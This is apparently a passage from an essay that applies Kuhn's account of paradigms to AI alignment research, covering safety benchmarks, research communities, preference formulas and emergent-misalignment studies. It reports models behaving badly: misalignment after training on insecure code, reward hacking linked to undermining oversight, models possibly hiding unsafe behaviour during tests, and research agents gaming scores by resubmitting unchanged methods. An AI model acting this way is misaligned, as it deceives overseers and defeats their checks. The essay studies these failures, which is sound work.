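Scoring safety takes even more judgment. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) point out that a more capable model may be less safe because it can do more harm. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests that a model passes. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their scale. A model that is rude in 2 per cent of tests therefore usually gets the same score as one that explains how to make a weapon in 2 per cent of tests.

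A pass-or-fail test can be appropriate, as when regulators require an airliner's passengers to get out within 90 seconds. Yu and colleagues object to treating the share of failures as the probability of harm. Safety engineers estimate how often a dangerous event will happen in use, whereas the failure rate on most benchmarks depends on which prompts the designers chose. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The first two columns of figures here are theirs, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and the last follows from their formula.

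| Type of request | Refused in the benchmark | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, equivalent to about 11,500 and 1,200 per million, which don't follow from their own rates. Both sets of results support their conclusion that refusal rates that look fairly similar can go with very different amounts of exposure. The calculation leaves out severity and assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's.

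The review also found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks test only for risks that researchers already understand, mostly with fixed prompts. Only two of the 210 test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Fixed prompts are convenient for comparing models but poor at revealing new kinds of failure.

Safety benchmarks for AI agents, which can send emails, run programs and spend money, don't yet produce scores that agree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and classifies them by six features, including how realistic the test environment is, who or what puts pressure on the agent, and whether the score also counts useful work. Many measure only safety, so an agent that refused to do anything could look perfectly safe.

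Li and colleagues then ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they disagree as much as possible. They got 0.10. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. Twelve models is a small sample, and the benchmarks covered different dangers, such as obeying a harmful request and following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. A model could easily avoid one and not the other. The result therefore suggests that nobody should call a model the safest based on one benchmark, though it doesn't show that any of the four is a bad test.

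Burden and colleagues find divisions throughout AI evaluation. From more than 125 papers they identify six "paradigms": benchmarking, evals, construct-oriented, exploratory, real-world impact and TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). They define a paradigm as a framework that groups studies with similar methods, goals and assumptions, which is close to Kuhn's wide sense of the word. But they sorted papers, whereas Kuhn came to think that one should identify the community first. They also say that their categories aren't rigid, which makes the six look more like Rowbottom's overlapping matrices than the schools of early electrical research.

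Even so, people in different groups can misunderstand one another. AI developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to find out whether a system is safe to release, while businesses use the phrase for tests of whether it can do a particular job. Researchers who work with benchmarks usually report an average, while those who do evals often look for the worst case, for example by "red-teaming", in which people or programs try to provoke a model into behaving badly. One team might report that a model behaved safely on 99.9 per cent of 10,000 prompts, and another might find a single prompt that makes it misbehave every time. Both results could be correct, and the developer would still have to decide which matters more for releasing the model.

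## Whether AI alignment is preparadigmatic

Disagreements like this are partly why many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic. They usually mean that it has no shared framework for choosing problems and judging solutions. But the word covers several complaints, and one could apply to a field without the others.

Dovetail is a group that works on agent foundations, the attempt to describe mathematically what an agent is and how it reasons. Its page *Pre-paradigmatic* says the field has no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods, although researchers agree on a cluster of problems for which they want a paradigm.

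Others doubt that researchers agree even on the problems. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, thinks there is little use in asking whether a system is aligned in general, and that we need to ask for whom it is aligned, how well, and what must be given up for it. On this view, alignment is largely a question of governance. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), many safety researchers would probably accept that their field includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, yet in practice people often treat work on some of these harms as marginal. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third annual survey of the field's research agendas, matches agendas to a list of problems. It lists 24 agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values and six that bear on getting a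 system to accept correction or shutdown. But its compilers call the list of problems "noncanonical" and tie it to one view of the field.

A third complaint is that researchers have no agreed standards of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers must show what it will not do, even under attack. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and Navaie coded it alone. A paper also can't normally cite a replication of a new result it reports, so most physics papers might fail this test too.

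The complaint most relevant to Kuhn's account is that there is no result the whole field respects. Kuhn thought scientists could do without agreed definitions or stated standards if they had learned from the same solved problems. As a remedy, Navaie proposes a written code of eight principles and a rubric for scoring papers against them. Kuhn would probably have expected little from a code without solved problems, but engineers do rely on written requirements, and alignment may be closer to engineering.

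### Shimi's and Kwa's readings

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, contrasted his field with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory computational problems require. A complexity theorist can usually classify a new paper without knowing who wrote it, because it contains one of a few familiar kinds of result, such as a proof that no program can solve some problem faster than a certain limit. In alignment, Shimi found that he could make his best guess by using the author's name and a few keywords to identify the school the work belonged to.

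*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) offers some support for this. The study used a program to sort about 3,200 papers and forum posts into five clusters by the wording of their titles and abstracts. Different authors dominated different clusters, although the program had not used their names.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, advised researchers in a preparadigmatic field to put a lot of effort into explaining their "frames", roughly their assumptions and ways of approaching the subject. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, replies that a field doesn't acquire a paradigm by averaging everyone's frames. He thinks people often misunderstand "preparadigmatic", and cites the passage in *Structure* where Kuhn says paradigms win acceptance by solving a few problems that practitioners already consider acute. Kwa argues that someone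 has to do work that people with other frames find impressive, so researchers should find out which problems their rivals consider important and try to solve those.

Kuhn's history supports Kwa here. Franklin's best argument was his explanation of the Leyden jar rather than a longer account of his assumptions. But anyone who touched a charged jar knew it needed explaining, and alignment researchers would need a problem about as hard to ignore. One candidate is how to tell whether a model that passes a safety test would behave differently outside the test, since evaluators, interpretability researchers and theorists all have reason to care.

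Kwa also thinks people overrate Kuhn in discussions of alignment, and he wants evidence beyond the case studies in *Structure*. He expects theories of AI agents to be more like biology than physics, with few elegant laws and much work left even after researchers can understand one another. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Kuhn allowed that a science might have few formulas or none, and one of his own examples of a community was a group of biologists. Kwa's most interesting reason is that alignment researchers mostly agree about ends and are confused about means, whereas physicists without a shared framework may disagree even about what counts as an explanation. That may be true within some groups, but LaCroix's question "for whom?" suggests that the ends are also unsettled.

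### Finding the groups

In his revised account, Kuhn first identifies scientific communities and then asks what each one shares. Most published maps of alignment start from subject matter instead. Kirchner and colleagues labelled their clusters agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They say the choice of five was partly subjective, and that articles with similar wording may use different methods. Stuart Armstrong is among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters, so at least some of them are topics rather than separate communities. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) linked terms that occur together in peer-reviewed papers and found four clusters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used citations in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Citations are closer to what Kuhn had in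 mind because they show whose work people read, but the study looked only for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, three areas chosen in advance.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, using keywords to assign each paper to AI safety, AI ethics or both. In their account, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as a problem of justice. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations are within one group, and that 5 per cent of the papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two.

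The division is probably real but less sharp than these figures suggest. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller also report that safety researchers have 73.5 per cent of their collaborations within their own side, and ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. For every 100 collaborations within safety, these rates imply about 77 within ethics and 36 across the divide, so 177 out of 213, or 83.1 per cent, stay within one side. The figures therefore fit a calculation that either left out the authors with mixed records or assigned each of them to one side.

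*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) comes closest to Kuhn's method. The paper describes two communities that study what happens inside language models, and classifies authors by background and professional networks. One community grew out of natural language processing (NLP) research and had its own workshop from 2018 and its own track at a major conference from 2020. The other calls its work mechanistic interpretability. Its members often came from outside the field, drawn by the argument that AI might threaten human survival, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) likewise reports that the NLP researchers were at first mostly unaware of the mechanistic work.

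The two communities used such similar methods that the newcomers sometimes rediscovered old results. One popular guide to mechanistic interpretability counted a technique as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited for that technique. A historian who identified communities by their methods might have seen only one, and missed a division that affected what people read.

Agent foundations researchers are also easy to recognise by where they publish. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, a curated website, and applied work as preprints. Roytburg and Miller's conference data would therefore miss most of the agent foundations group. The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster wrote up to 45 per cent of its articles, compared with 13 per cent for the top five in the tool alignment cluster, which deals with systems such as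 language models.

Researchers who work on training methods look more like an ordinary part of academic machine learning. The four most prolific authors in the agent alignment cluster, which covers systems trained by reinforcement learning, were all professors at Berkeley. Evaluations had no cluster in 2022, but *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gave them a separate category, with 34 papers on testing for capabilities and 13 on whether systems can carry out long tasks alone. These are counts of papers by topic, so they don't show whether evaluators form one community or several.

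### Two groups and the three marks

The next question is whether a group's shared framework is mature, meaning that it identifies challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and lets able people be confident of solving them.

Mechanistic interpretability fits Kuhn's account of puzzle-solving fairly well. People in the field broadly agree, for example, that it is a problem when a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to separate a larger network's activity into simpler features. Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-up studies from the next year or so.

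The group also has solved problems that can guide work on new ones. If a language model has read "ABABA", it can predict "B" using components called induction heads, which find an earlier "A" and the letter that followed it. To explain a different behaviour, a researcher can likewise start by looking for the components responsible and checking what happens when she alters them.

The group has learned from this example without agreeing on what "mechanistic" means. Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed a definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts it. Under this definition, a valid explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, make testable predictions and trace a continuous chain of causes. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that requiring a complete path from input to output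 excludes most early work in the field, and that induction heads explain only one part of such a path. A strict definition would therefore exclude one of the group's best examples, which fits Kuhn's view that scientists can share examples without agreeing on rules.

Alignment research largely lacks the assurance of success found in normal science. When sparse autoencoders give disappointing results, researchers tend to question the method rather than the person who used it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists a "pragmatic" branch of interpretability, whose members use simple tools on specific safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. If members of a group disagree about whether its original aim is achievable, the group is not yet doing normal science, at least with respect to that aim.

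Agent foundations has fewer solved problems to learn from. Dovetail says that its researchers share a cluster of problems, but it states many of them as requests for a definition. A puzzle in Kuhn's sense comes with some idea of what a solution would look like, whereas it is hard to say in advance what would make a definition of agency correct. There are exceptions. For example, in 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues set out a criterion for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, and showed that a program could meet it. Other researchers could learn from that solution, but it gives little guidance on most of the field's other problems, and even a capable newcomer has no assurance of solving them.

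On Kuhn's 1969 account, therefore, alignment as a whole may have no shared paradigm, but several groups within it have their own, at different stages of maturity. Interpretability has much of the first two marks, and agent foundations has part of the first. This description is more useful than calling the whole field preparadigmatic, because it identifies what each group lacks. It also casts doubt on the inference some people draw that most preparadigmatic work will be discarded. The Leyden jar, for example, came from a school whose members were trying to bottle electricity as a fluid, and electricians continued to use it.

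### Agreeing too early

Shimi agreed that alignment needed paradigms but warned against adopting only one. Researchers could all study a single abstraction, such as agency, until the solution became obvious, but he thought a science's first paradigm seldom suits the questions that later prove fundamental, and that better ones take decades or centuries to arrive. They could instead settle on definitions of "AI" and "well-behaved" now, but they might then solve the wrong problem. Some readers replied that nobody was asking for an early consensus. Shimi said he had heard people call for one only in private conversations, so it is hard to know how common the demand was.

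Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that exploration may be a strength, because it helps keep a field from becoming rigid. Whether they are right depends on how much concentrated work a solution needs. Suppose 100 researchers have five years and five approaches, exactly one of which can work. If the working approach needs 100 researcher-years, dividing equally among all five guarantees success. If it needs 250, an equal split is certain to fail, and they would do better to pick two approaches, for a 40 per cent chance of success, or even one, for 20 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure for alignment, so neither exploration nor consensus is obviously the cautious choice.

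In a conversation between two people who work on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, one said they had once wanted the field to become paradigmatic, but now wanted it to be able to create a paradigm, recognise when it was failing and replace it. For this, researchers would need better ways to agree on what counts as progress, such as journals, published reviews and debates. The other worried that an official ranking of research would encourage people to aim for a high ranking and conform. A reader suggested, as a test, taking results that researchers now regard as progress and checking how people judged them when they were new.

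Better procedures won't end every disagreement, because alignment researchers differ over how much they can learn about far more capable systems from experiments on present ones. The possible views range from expecting methods that work now to keep working, which would make alignment an ordinary experimental science, to treating success now as no evidence at all. Two people can accept the same experimental result and still disagree about whether it is progress, and they may be unable to settle the matter before the more capable systems exist. They could still agree on what each research agenda assumes and whether it would help if it succeeded. That consensus is more modest than a paradigm, but people can reach it while working on different things.

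### What Kuhn's cases lack

The astronomers Kuhn describes wanted to understand the planets, whereas alignment researchers want to make a system safe. Because of this difference, the part of Kuhn's account that fits alignment worst is the assurance that a problem has a solution. Engineers can get some assurance from devices that already work, but nobody has built a system far more capable than people and shown it to be safe. Testing can't fully provide that assurance either. Navaie notes that the possible inputs to a capable system are effectively unlimited, and that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test. Kuhn's account of learning from solved problems still applies, since people can learn to build things this way as well as to explain them.

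The planets stayed the same while astronomers changed their minds about them, but companies replace AI models within months. The systems that alignment researchers study therefore change even without a scientific revolution, and a result may describe a system that few people still use by the time anyone has checked it. Kuhn thought that normal science becomes precise because researchers study the same phenomena for years, and that anomalies persist until someone deals with them. In alignment, an anomaly may vanish because the next model doesn't show it.

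Solved problems can survive a change in the systems being studied. The researchers who had traced small circuits of neurons in image classifiers turned to language models in 2021, and their approach led to the discovery of induction heads. Researchers disagree about whether today's methods will survive a much larger change. In one exchange, a researcher said it was obvious that new paradigms would replace them before anyone built a superintelligence. Another thought that careful use of present methods might reduce the risk of handing control to a superintelligence to perhaps 25 per cent.

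AI alignment may also have a deadline. Astronomers worked on Ptolemy's puzzles for well over a thousand years without one. In Kuhn's account, crises expose a bad framework, but researchers have to survive the failures that lead to a crisis in order to study them. If the first serious failure of a very capable system could be irreversible, alignment researchers can't wait for failures to accumulate. They would have to act on something like Constant's presumptive anomaly, where theory predicts that a design will fail under conditions it has not yet met. Kuhn held that scientists make their fastest detailed progress when they stop arguing about foundations. A deadline doesn't weaken that claim. If anything, it makes the speed more valuable, but it also makes a wrong choice of foundations more harmful.

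Finally, companies and governments set many of the field's problems. This undermines Kuhn's picture of a community that picks its own puzzles, but normal science is still possible if someone breaks an outside demand into manageable tasks, as DARPA did for speech recognition. Outside influence also makes agreement harder to interpret. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many language researchers now call their work "mechanistic", and suggest that grants, students and attention encouraged them to do so. If researchers adopt a label because it helps them get funding, they may look more united even though their views have not changed.

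## What alignment researchers share, component by component

People can call themselves alignment researchers without sharing much else, so a better test is what they have in common when they work. Matching Kuhn's four components to alignment takes some interpretation, because researchers rarely describe their work in his terms. A formula or picture that one group relies on may also mean little to another.

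### A formula for preferences

The best candidate for a symbolic generalization comes from training on human feedback, a common way of getting a language model to behave as people want. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are the two responses, P is the probability that a person prefers a, and r gives each response a number called its reward. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, people prefer each response half the time. If a's reward is higher by 1, they prefer a 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 per cent. Developers usually fit r to a large set of people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses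 with a high reward.

Researchers who work on training methods use this formula much as physicists use f = ma. They state it near the start of a paper, as *TLRS-DPO* (2026) and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) do, and then manipulate it mathematically. Other groups use it less. Agent foundations researchers draw on formulas from probability and decision theory, and someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may not need a formula.

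Like f = ma, the formula is partly a definition. Developers can infer a response's reward only from people's choices, and for a single pair they can always find rewards that fit. If 60 per cent of people prefer one response to the other, a gap of 0.41 between the rewards fits. The formula therefore rules out nothing about one pair, just as f = ma rules out no motion of a single particle. It rules something out only because a response must keep the same reward in every comparison, as a body must keep the same mass in every problem. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer A to B, and 73 per cent prefer B to C. The gap between A and C must then be 2, so 88 per cent should prefer A to C. If only 60 per cent do, no choice of rewards fits all three results.

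That is a claim about people, and it could be false. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) calls it a strong assumption that real preferences fit the formula, and adds that the formula gives only the probability of a preference, not its strength. If half the population badly wants A and the other half badly wants B, the reward gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared. That single number leaves out LaCroix's question of whom a system is aligned for.

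When people's choices don't fit the formula, researchers can redefine "reward" or decide that the formula has limits. Kuhn's physicists had the same two options with resistance. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* calls r a "latent true reward function", as though it existed before anyone wrote the formula down. It is easier to believe that one person with settled tastes has such a function than that a crowd does.

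### A new form of the same formula

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains a language model directly on people's choices without first fitting r. It starts from a result about the model that best balances a high reward against staying close to the original model. For that best model,

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

where π(y) is the probability that the best model gives response y to the prompt, and π₀(y) is the same probability for the original model. The number β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the original, and Z is the same for every response to a given prompt. Z therefore cancels when we subtract one reward from another, which leaves

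P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)))

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b. The expression in brackets is then 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, so the formula gives a 67 per cent chance that people prefer a. DPO adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

DPO looks like an application of a law-sketch. The overall form stays the same, and the researcher substitutes a new expression for r, as a physicist substitutes mg sin θ for the force on a pendulum. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", also describes seeing one thing as another. But the DPO formula, unlike the pendulum equation, follows by algebra alone from the result about the best model, and it applies to the same data as before. DPO is therefore closer to Euler's reworking of Newton's mechanics than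 to Huygens's step from one kind of pendulum to another.

Using the new form still takes judgment. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that DPO matches the older method only under an assumption that usually stays implicit. A researcher has to decide when she can rely on that assumption, much as a student has to decide when she can ignore the weight of the string. There is also weak evidence, from a single slip, that people copy the formula rather than derive it. *TLRS-DPO*, which treats DPO as the foundation of modern methods, expresses the reward with 1/β but prints the standard training formula, which uses β and so doesn't match. The slip matters little in practice, since researchers tune β anyway.

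### Three pictures of a language model

Kuhn's models range from useful comparisons to beliefs about what exists. Alignment researchers often picture an AI system as an agent that has goals and chooses actions to achieve them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, uses a cautious version of this picture. In case training fails, it treats the system as an "untrusted insider" and borrows methods from computer security, such as monitoring the system and restricting its access. Someone can use this comparison without believing the system wants anything. Agent foundations researchers take the picture more literally, because they are trying to say what an agent is.

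Others picture a language model as playing characters. It has learned from text by and about every sort of person, real and fictional, so it can write in any of their voices, and later training makes a helpful assistant its usual role. Interpretability researchers treat a model's internal activity at any moment, which is a long list of numbers, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They think certain directions in this space correspond to features such as a topic or a tone, and they test this by pushing the activity along one direction and watching how the model's answers change.

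The choice of picture affects how people explain emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave this name to their finding that a language model trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, explain it by combining characters with directions. They compared the activity of OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after training on bad answers, and found ten features that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One of them, the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Pushing GPT-4o towards this feature caused misbehaviour, and pushing a misbehaving model away from it suppressed the misbehaviour. On their account, the model has already learned to imitate villains from its original training text. Imitating one makes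 the narrow bad answers more likely, so the new training strengthens the imitation, and the model then imitates the villain on other questions too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, call persona features a leading explanation of emergent misalignment and trace them to web documents about villains and domination. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, instead attribute emergent misalignment to excessive training, because the models they studied had nearly always learned most of the narrow task before they began to misbehave outside it.

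Someone who thinks in terms of characters will ask where the villain came from, while one who thinks in terms of overtraining will ask when to stop training. This fits Kuhn's claim that models help determine which puzzles a group recognises. Both explanations could be right, since the villain character might become dominant only late in training. Meanwhile, supporters of either explanation can use the same data, just as chemists could share combining weights while disagreeing about atoms.

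Shah and colleagues also state their beliefs about the future. They plan for large models that learn by gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments, and they see no fundamental barrier to superhuman ability "under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted)". They also assume that ability won't jump sharply while computing power and research effort grow gradually. They choose their puzzles based on these assumptions, favouring methods that developers could quickly add to existing training and leaving new risks from superintelligence for later.

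A belief that people list as an assumption is a weaker commitment than most of Kuhn's models, which scientists seldom feel a need to state. This "paradigm" also belongs to the engineers who build AI systems. If those engineers changed their methods, alignment researchers might face a crisis that began outside their community, as Kuhn thought could happen when one specialty has to absorb another's instrument.

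### Evidence now, relevance later

Kuhn lists social usefulness as a value that scientists may or may not hold. Alignment researchers almost have to hold it, but they disagree about how to weigh it against rigour. Shah and colleagues describe a choice between approaches that might offer general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, and ad hoc, empirical approaches that would be ready sooner. They concentrate on the empirical ones because they think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. An agent foundations researcher could value rigour and usefulness just as highly and still choose differently, if she expects the ad hoc methods to fail when it matters.

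Beliefs about the future also help explain why researchers disagree about how much they can learn about far more capable models from present ones. If ability grows without large jumps, as Shah and colleagues assume, researchers can reasonably test methods for the next generation of models on the current one. Someone who expects a jump will give the same experiments less weight, though she may value evidence just as much. Some apparent conflicts of values in alignment are therefore disagreements about how AI will develop.

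Rigour and usefulness conflict more directly in two studies of emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) examined a single model. Before training it on bad data, Nadaf identified a few directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one, and then blocked them during the training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas blocking random directions changed nothing. This is good evidence about the cause in that model. But blocking the directions also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, so it would be a poor remedy for a developer who wanted to keep that behaviour.

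Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o and 12 open models, whose inner workings anyone can examine, and looked for a point to stop training the open ones. Where misalignment appeared, the models had learned on average 93 per cent of the narrow task by the last safe point. A developer can stop training early without knowing about directions or why this works.

### Emergent misalignment as an exemplar

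Betley and colleagues' experiment is a plausible exemplar because many people have built on it. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and receives code with security flaws but no warning about them. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To exclude nonsense, they counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

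Nadaf reports that 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Kuhn thought a field should apply its margin of permissible error consistently, and this gap shows how far alignment is from being able to do so.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on nearly the same data, except that the users said they needed the flawed code for a security course. The misbehaviour on other questions largely disappeared, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered as well as its flaws.

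Later researchers built on different parts of the experiment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested proposed remedies, while the other two studies in the table examined how far the effect extends and how to prevent it.

| Study | What it took over | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The coding requests and 44 of the test questions | New answers to the requests, bad advice in eight other subjects, reinforcement learning, a stricter grader |
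| Schreiber and Goldstein | The comparison of secure with insecure code, and the main fine-tuning settings | Twelve open models, and 240 unfinished sentences in place of the eight questions |
| Dubiński and colleagues | The insecure code, the security-course version and the eight questions | Remedies during or after training, and questions with cues from the training data |

Wang and colleagues found that training a model on bad advice about car maintenance was enough to make it misaligned. The model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. In their experiments, further training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code appeared to remove nearly all the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

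Dubiński and colleagues then cast doubt on the cures. One was to mix harmless conversations into the insecure code. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they told it to format its answers as Python code, 22 per cent of them were misaligned. Another cure, training models on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, left a similar weakness. They also found misalignment in a model trained on the security-course version, the original control, when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

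This is what Nickles meant when he argued that scientists change exemplars by using them. In 2025, the security-course version seemed to show that a harmless purpose prevents misalignment, but it now shows that such a purpose may only keep the usual questions from revealing it.

### Whether a demonstration can be an exemplar

Kuhn's exemplars are solved problems. Betley and colleagues solved the experimental puzzle of how to produce broad misbehaviour cheaply and measure it against a control, though they did not solve the problem they demonstrated. A newcomer can reuse their solution by training a model on another narrow fault, testing it elsewhere and comparing it with a harmless version.

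Much of the later work copies files and settings, as General Electric copied Whittle's engine. But researchers have also applied the pattern to less similar cases. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is about reward hacking, in which a model passes coding tests by cheating instead of solving the task. Earlier work had found that models that learn to cheat this way may also cooperate with malicious users and try to undermine oversight. Seeing this cheating as similar to insecure code takes more imagination than reusing a dataset, because the training rewards the model for passing tests and contains no examples of bad answers to imitate.

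*Shallow Beliefs* also shows why a demonstration is not enough. Telling the model during training that its only goal was to pass the tests prevented the broader misbehaviour. Training it first on documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws did not, although the model said it agreed with them. Researchers could use the experiment to compare the two remedies, but it gave them no way to tell in advance which would work. Dubiński and colleagues' results make clear that it also could not show them what a lasting remedy looks like. Students learn from the inclined plane both how to begin and what a correct answer is, while researchers have so far learned mostly how to begin from emergent misalignment.

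It is nevertheless one of the few examples that several groups share. Researchers in training methods, in interpretability and in evaluation have all used it. Agent foundations researchers can cite it as a reason for concern, but it gives them little help in defining an agent.

### Puzzles for automated researchers

Some alignment problems already have agreed tests, and AI systems have begun to work on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five AI agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, posted the result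 and code to a shared forum, and started again.

Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that it closed. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, so an agent gained little by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. For example, a method that closed 50 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 2 per cent on another would score 10 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for an ordinary average.

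The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults, including on benchmarks they had never seen. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck.

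These tasks fit Kuhn's description of a puzzle well. The group has accepted means of solving them and a test for success, and the agents mostly used familiar tools. For power-seeking, 95 per cent of the agents' methods used preference training, usually DPO. But the tasks fit partly because Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks could measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks that are too vague to supervise easily, and that work on them can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Such a task is not yet a puzzle in Kuhn's sense if the group has no way to recognise a solution.

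Chen and colleagues became more careful about this. In an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a remedy works. They dropped that phrase from the later version and added "well-characterized" to the title. The change is sensible, since fallible humans choose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

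### Tacit knowledge in a model

None of the agents served an apprenticeship. Each attempt began in a fresh session, and only written notes, papers and code passed from one to the next. But Claude Opus 4.8 may have brought tacit knowledge to the task and needed only written examples to apply it. It had already learned from a great deal of human writing, and nobody can state as rules what it learned about which methods are promising. The agents' work is therefore compatible with the idea that researchers need knowledge they can't put into words.

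Those examples seemed to help. On sycophancy, agents given the survey of earlier research closed 29.4 per cent of the gap, while agents without it closed 20.7 per cent. In a separate comparison, removing the forum lowered the share closed from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each condition had only one run, so these differences could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human researcher's idea to start from, and this did not improve the agents' results. The researchers' experience may still be valuable. They could only pass on their ideas in writing, and if Polanyi and Kuhn are right, a written proposal leaves out much of what an experienced person knows. That knowledge would show in how the person responds when the first attempt fails. A better test would let people see their results and revise their methods, as the agents could.

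Experienced researchers also learn standards of conduct, but the agents needed explicit rules. One program checked their code before each run, and another searched the records afterwards for cheating and found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation. Human researchers sometimes do this too, but most have learned that their colleagues disapprove.

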